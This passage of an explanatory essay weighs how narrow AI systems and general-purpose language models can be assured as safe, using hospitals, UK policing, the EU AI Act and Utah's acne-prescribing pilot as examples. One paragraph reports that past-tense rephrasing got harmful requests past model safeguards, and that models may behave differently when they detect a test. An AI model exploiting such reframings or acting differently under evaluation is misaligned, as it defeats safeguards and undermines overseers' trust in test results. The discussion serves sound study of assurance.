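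Next, the team lists hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. Here, one hazard is that the classifier misses a case and a doctor sends the patient home. The team estimates the likelihood and severity of each hazard, which together make up its risk, and decides how much risk is tolerable.

Hazards include more than malfunctions, because a system can do harm while doing exactly what its designers wanted. Khlaaf illustrates this with two rules for a self-driving car. The car must get into the right lane before a turn, and it must not cross into a lane if this would force another driver to brake, speed up or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that forces its way across traffic to make its turn obeys the first rule but breaks the second.

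The team then measures the classifier's errors on cases within the domain, preferably with independent testers. After release, it monitors whether real cases still fit the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) stresses that any safety guarantee stops holding when a system leaves its domain, so someone has to notice when that happens and know what to do.

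Even a narrow network is harder to assure than a machine part. A bolt breaks at random, at a rate engineers can measure. Ordinary software fails systematically, because of design flaws that engineers can look for in the code. But as Khlaaf points out, the design of a neural network determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Engineers couldn't have predicted from the code that the Mount Sinai classifier would do worse at the NIH.

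### What breaks when the task is open

Now suppose the hospital gives all its staff a language model and lets them use it as they like.

| Step | Pneumonia classifier | Language model open to all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task | Say whether an X-ray shows pneumonia | Do whatever the user types |
| State the domain | Adults, two machines, ward X-rays | No stated limits |
| List hazards | Missed cases, false alarms | A new list for every use |
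| Measure error | Compare with agreed diagnoses | No agreed right answer for much of the work |
| Monitor | Watch for new machines or patients | Hardly any request is plainly out of bounds |

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) focuses mainly on the fourth row. An image classifier either names the right category or doesn't, but a summary of a patient's notes can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving out an important one. Relins and Birks also cite experiments with computer code, which should be the easiest output to check. Programs that passed automatic tests were often still unfit for use.

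This argument is strongest for essays and analyses. But many tasks people give a language model have a right answer, such as copying a dose from a chart into a letter, and a hospital can count such errors.

Their other argument applies even where measurement is possible. The builders of a narrow system have to define its task and measure its errors, so they do much of the safety work whether or not they care about safety. With a general model, that work is optional, and busy organisations often skip it.

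According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the variety of possible uses makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure mode. In one study it describes, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as before on standard tests. In other experiments, people got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, and test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The report concludes that computer scientists can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid particular harmful behaviours, though mature safety-critical industries often have to give such assurances about their products.

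### How many tests would be enough

For a single, well-defined use, the number of tests needed is easy to work out. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 299 tests in a row with a probability of 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So after 299 tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the system fails one test, the hospital needs 473 tests in all to reach the same confidence.

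If staff have 200 separate uses for the model, testing each one takes about 60,000 cases.

| What the hospital wants to establish, with 95% confidence | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| One use fails less than 1% of the time | 299 |
| The same for each of 200 uses, taken separately | 59,800 |
| The same for all 200 uses at once | 165,200 |
| One use fails less than once in 100,000 cases | about 300,000 |

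The third row is larger than the second because testing more uses makes it more likely that some will pass by chance. If all 200 uses failed slightly more than 1% of the time, about ten of them would still pass all 299 tests.

Good systems can also fail the test. A model that fails on average once in 200 cases, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure.

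The hospital could save effort by estimating the average failure rate from 300 cases drawn at random from everything its staff do with the model. But if the 200 uses are equally common, the model could get one of them wrong every time and add only half a percentage point to the average. A low average is therefore little reassurance to someone whose job consists of that one use.

More seriously, the result covers only cases like those tested. Suppose all 299 test letters were about adults, and the model is later used to write letters about children too. If these make up 5% of all its letters and 30% of them are wrong, its overall failure rate is 1.5% even if it makes no mistakes about adults, and testing more letters about adults wouldn't have revealed this.

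Two hundred narrow systems would need as many tests as one language model with 200 uses to give the same assurance. But few organisations could afford to build that many systems, while any organisation can start using a language model for 200 purposes in an afternoon.

### Police work

Relins and Birks make their case using the example of policing in the United Kingdom. Forces there have long used narrow systems for tasks such as matching faces, and people now promote general models for drafting reports, summarising intelligence and deciding which calls are urgent.

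A researcher can check a narrow system for bias by comparing its error rates across ethnic groups. Bias in written reports is harder to detect. A model might describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a researcher could have to read thousands of reports closely to find the pattern. A new version of the model may show different patterns, so the researcher would have to start again.

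Police guidance usually answers such worries by requiring an officer to check the output. Relins and Birks think this is incoherent for much of the work. An officer who receives a risk score can weigh it against other things they know, but an officer who receives a summary of 40 documents has to read all 40 to find out what it leaves out, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Suppose writing the summary takes an hour and checking it properly takes 50 minutes. The model then saves the force ten minutes. A five-minute skim would save 55 minutes but skip most of the check.

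Checking is sometimes much faster than doing, so "incoherent" goes too far. If a model searches a thousand pages and finds one that mentions a particular car, an officer can confirm it in seconds. But the officer can't tell as quickly whether the model missed another page.

Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can reliably reserve strict checks for "high-stakes" uses. A supervisor might rely on a seemingly routine summary of an incident report to decide whether a child is in danger. The hazard depends on how the text is used later, which its author may not know.

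Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one would do the job and they can build it. They also want police to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have worked out how to test them for particular police tasks, and an independent body to have the power to decide when the evidence is good enough. The preference for narrow tools is sensible. The pause is harder to judge, because they don't compare the models' mistakes with those of tired officers doing the same paperwork. Their reply is that once a force has reorganised its work around a tool, evidence that it works badly may come too late to change anything.

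### Whether a general model can be safe

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 edition of the international report.

Dobbe starts from the principle that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people, the procedures and the setting. The principle comes from system safety, the engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson. A component can be reliable, but it isn't safe or unsafe alone. Dobbe's examples show that a component's reliability doesn't determine whether the system is safe. A very accurate face-recognition system can be dangerous in the hands of someone who wants to persecute a minority. Flying is safe even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

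If this is right, no model is safe in isolation, whether it is a pneumonia classifier or a chatbot. So the principle alone doesn't make "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction. The weather example even counts slightly against the slogan, because there people built a safe system around an unreliable part.

Dobbe's case against general models in particular rests on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such limit, so designers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should and shouldn't do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. Companies then build products on models that other companies made, which further separates the people who know the software from those who know the job. For many safety-critical settings, he suggests simpler models or no AI at all. This is a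 serious reason to prefer a narrow design, but the problem is a matter of degree, so a small enough use of a general model might be acceptable.

Khlaaf proposes that developers carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. She argues that insisting on evaluating the model for every conceivable task first would be as unproductive as trying to certify vehicles in general. Each assessment would have its own operational design domain, which would describe the field of work, the people involved and what each of them is supposed to do, the ways into the system, and the groups it might treat unfairly.

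This makes the hospital's task possible, though still tedious. It could assess the system for discharge letters and appointment reminders this year and forbid all other uses. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an assessment has to cover the system as people will run it, because tests in which a safeguard worked may not have included the permissions and tools the model gets in use.

Khlaaf's method requires estimating how likely each hazard is, which she acknowledges is an open problem for AI systems. The method also doesn't stop a nurse from using the letter-writing tool for something else. A rule against other uses helps only if the software or the staff enforce it.

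### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a version of Khlaaf's idea. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker describes in the instructions and advertising. The Act counts police uses as high-risk, as Relins and Birks note, along with software for deciding which emergency patients need help first. The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

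A language model has no single intended purpose, so the EU AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. Their makers must document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. The makers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Meeting these requirements doesn't certify a model for any particular job. If a hospital starts using an ordinary chatbot to sort emergency patients, it has changed the chatbot's purpose and can legally become the maker of a high-risk system.

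That puts the duty on whoever chooses the use, which is reasonable, but they may know the least about the model. The hospital, for example, can't see the training data. Dobbe criticizes the Act for relying on product standards, which mainly cover technical measures and don't adequately cover how people will use a product.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, in its analysis of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says the European Commission can enforce the Act from 2 August 2026. The main rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them. For uses such as policing, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

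### The case for the general model

Narrow systems also have a poor record, as Relins and Birks concede. They cite research on face recognition that worked worse for some groups and on software for predicting who will reoffend. Methods for assuring narrow systems only help if teams apply them, and in medicine many teams don't. In the review of brain-tumour studies, for example, fewer than one in five had tested their models on outside data. A fair comparison would therefore be between systems with no fixed purpose and narrow systems as organisations actually build them, some of which have had very little assurance.

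A general model may also handle rare cases better, because broad training has covered more of them. Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual condition. A narrow system is wrong about 1% of ordinary patients and 80% of unusual ones, while a general model is wrong about 2% and 20%. The general model's overall error rate is slightly lower, at 2.4% compared with 2.6%, and it is far more accurate for patients with the unusual condition.

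The result changes if the narrow system can recognise unusual patients and refer them to a doctor, because its own errors then affect only about 1% of all patients. So the value of broad knowledge depends partly on whether a doctor is available. It also depends on evidence that the general model does better on rare cases, which are the hardest to collect for a test.

A hospital can also restrict a general-purpose model to one job. Relins and Birks argue that any system built on such a model still counts as general-purpose for assurance, however narrow it looks, because it inherits the model's biases and fluent rationalisations.

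Whether they are right depends on how the product confines the model. If the product still writes free text, most of their objections apply, even if the screen has only one button. If the model can only choose from a fixed list, the hospital can compare its choices with those of doctors, count the errors and break them down by group, so much of the old method of assurance works again. Their point about updates applies in both cases, since a new version of the model might choose differently and would need new tests.

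### Acne in Utah

Utah is trying out confinement of this sort. It has allowed Nolla Health to use an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to Athletech News, Nolla trained its technology on more than a million skin cases covering 1,600 conditions, far more than the system needs for its present job. Because those cases all come from one branch of medicine, the pilot illustrates confinement well but doesn't test it on a model trained on data from many fields.

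ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes tight limits on the system. It serves only adults in Utah, doesn't cover severe acne, and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. It works from pictures of the face and structured medical data, and can select only from treatment plans approved in advance.

The checks loosen in stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What a physician reviews |
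|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription | Everything, before the patient gets it |
| Second stage, covering 500 patients | The AI system | Its decisions, afterwards, every day |
| Third stage | The AI system | A sample, afterwards, every week |

This makes nearly every step of narrow assurance possible again. The task and domain are clear, and because the list contains only skin treatments, the system's worst possible prescription is much less dangerous than the worst a chatbot could suggest.

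The numbers of patients are small, though. If the first 100 all get suitable prescriptions, the physicians can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3%. A serious error that affects one patient in 1,000 would not appear among 100 patients about 90% of the time, or among 500 patients about 61% of the time. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, so they didn't agree with up to one in 25. Many of those may have been harmless differences of opinion, but how many can't be determined from the percentage alone.

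A short list also can't guarantee that the patient belongs in the pilot. Somebody or something has to recognise severe acne, or a rash that isn't acne, because a mild cream won't help someone whose real problem goes untreated. The list limits the harm of choosing the wrong treatment much better than the harm of missing a diagnosis.

State permission doesn't mean the state has found the system safe either. The Utah Department of Commerce says such agreements offer temporary relief from regulations while it collects evidence, and are not endorsements. When it allowed Doctronic's earlier prescribing pilot, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter of concern. The state replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which leaves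 open whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Confinement works only if cases outside the permitted job can be detected. Software called an out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each new input is and passes the highest-scoring inputs to a person. One simple score is the network's lack of confidence in its output. Another measures how far the network's internal representation of the input, a list of numbers, lies from those of the training examples.

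Suppose the hospital sets its detector to flag the most unusual 5% of ordinary X-rays, and that this setting catches 90% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 X-rays in 10,000 are unfamiliar, the detector flags 90 of them along with 495 ordinary ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct, and staff may start to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar X-rays.

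Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show that a network can fail for different reasons. For a car designed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have appeared in only a few training images. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that its training data did cover. A detector that measures distance from the training data has a good chance of catching the first two cases but could easily miss the third, because the sign is similar to the training data.

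A self-driving car that could go anywhere would have the whole world as its domain, so no situation could count as outside that domain. The same is true of a language model that accepts any request. Inputs can still be unfamiliar to the model, but they are hard to identify when the training data contain something similar to almost everything and its developer keeps those data secret. Similarity of subject can also mislead, as it did with the nearly solved boards on which Bhatia's puzzle model failed.

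A further problem arises when a broad model has a narrow job, because a request can resemble the model's training data and still fall outside that job. The training data may include plenty about dogs, for example, but a question about the right dose for a spaniel has no place in a hospital's letter-writing tool. The detector should therefore compare each request with the hospital's own past letters, not with all the training data. The letters are a much smaller and better-known collection, and they give the hospital back a boundary it can monitor.

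Overall similarity still isn't enough. A discharge letter that mentions a drug approved last week looks like other discharge letters except for one word, so a detector would probably let it through. Checking the drug's name against a list would catch it without a neural network.
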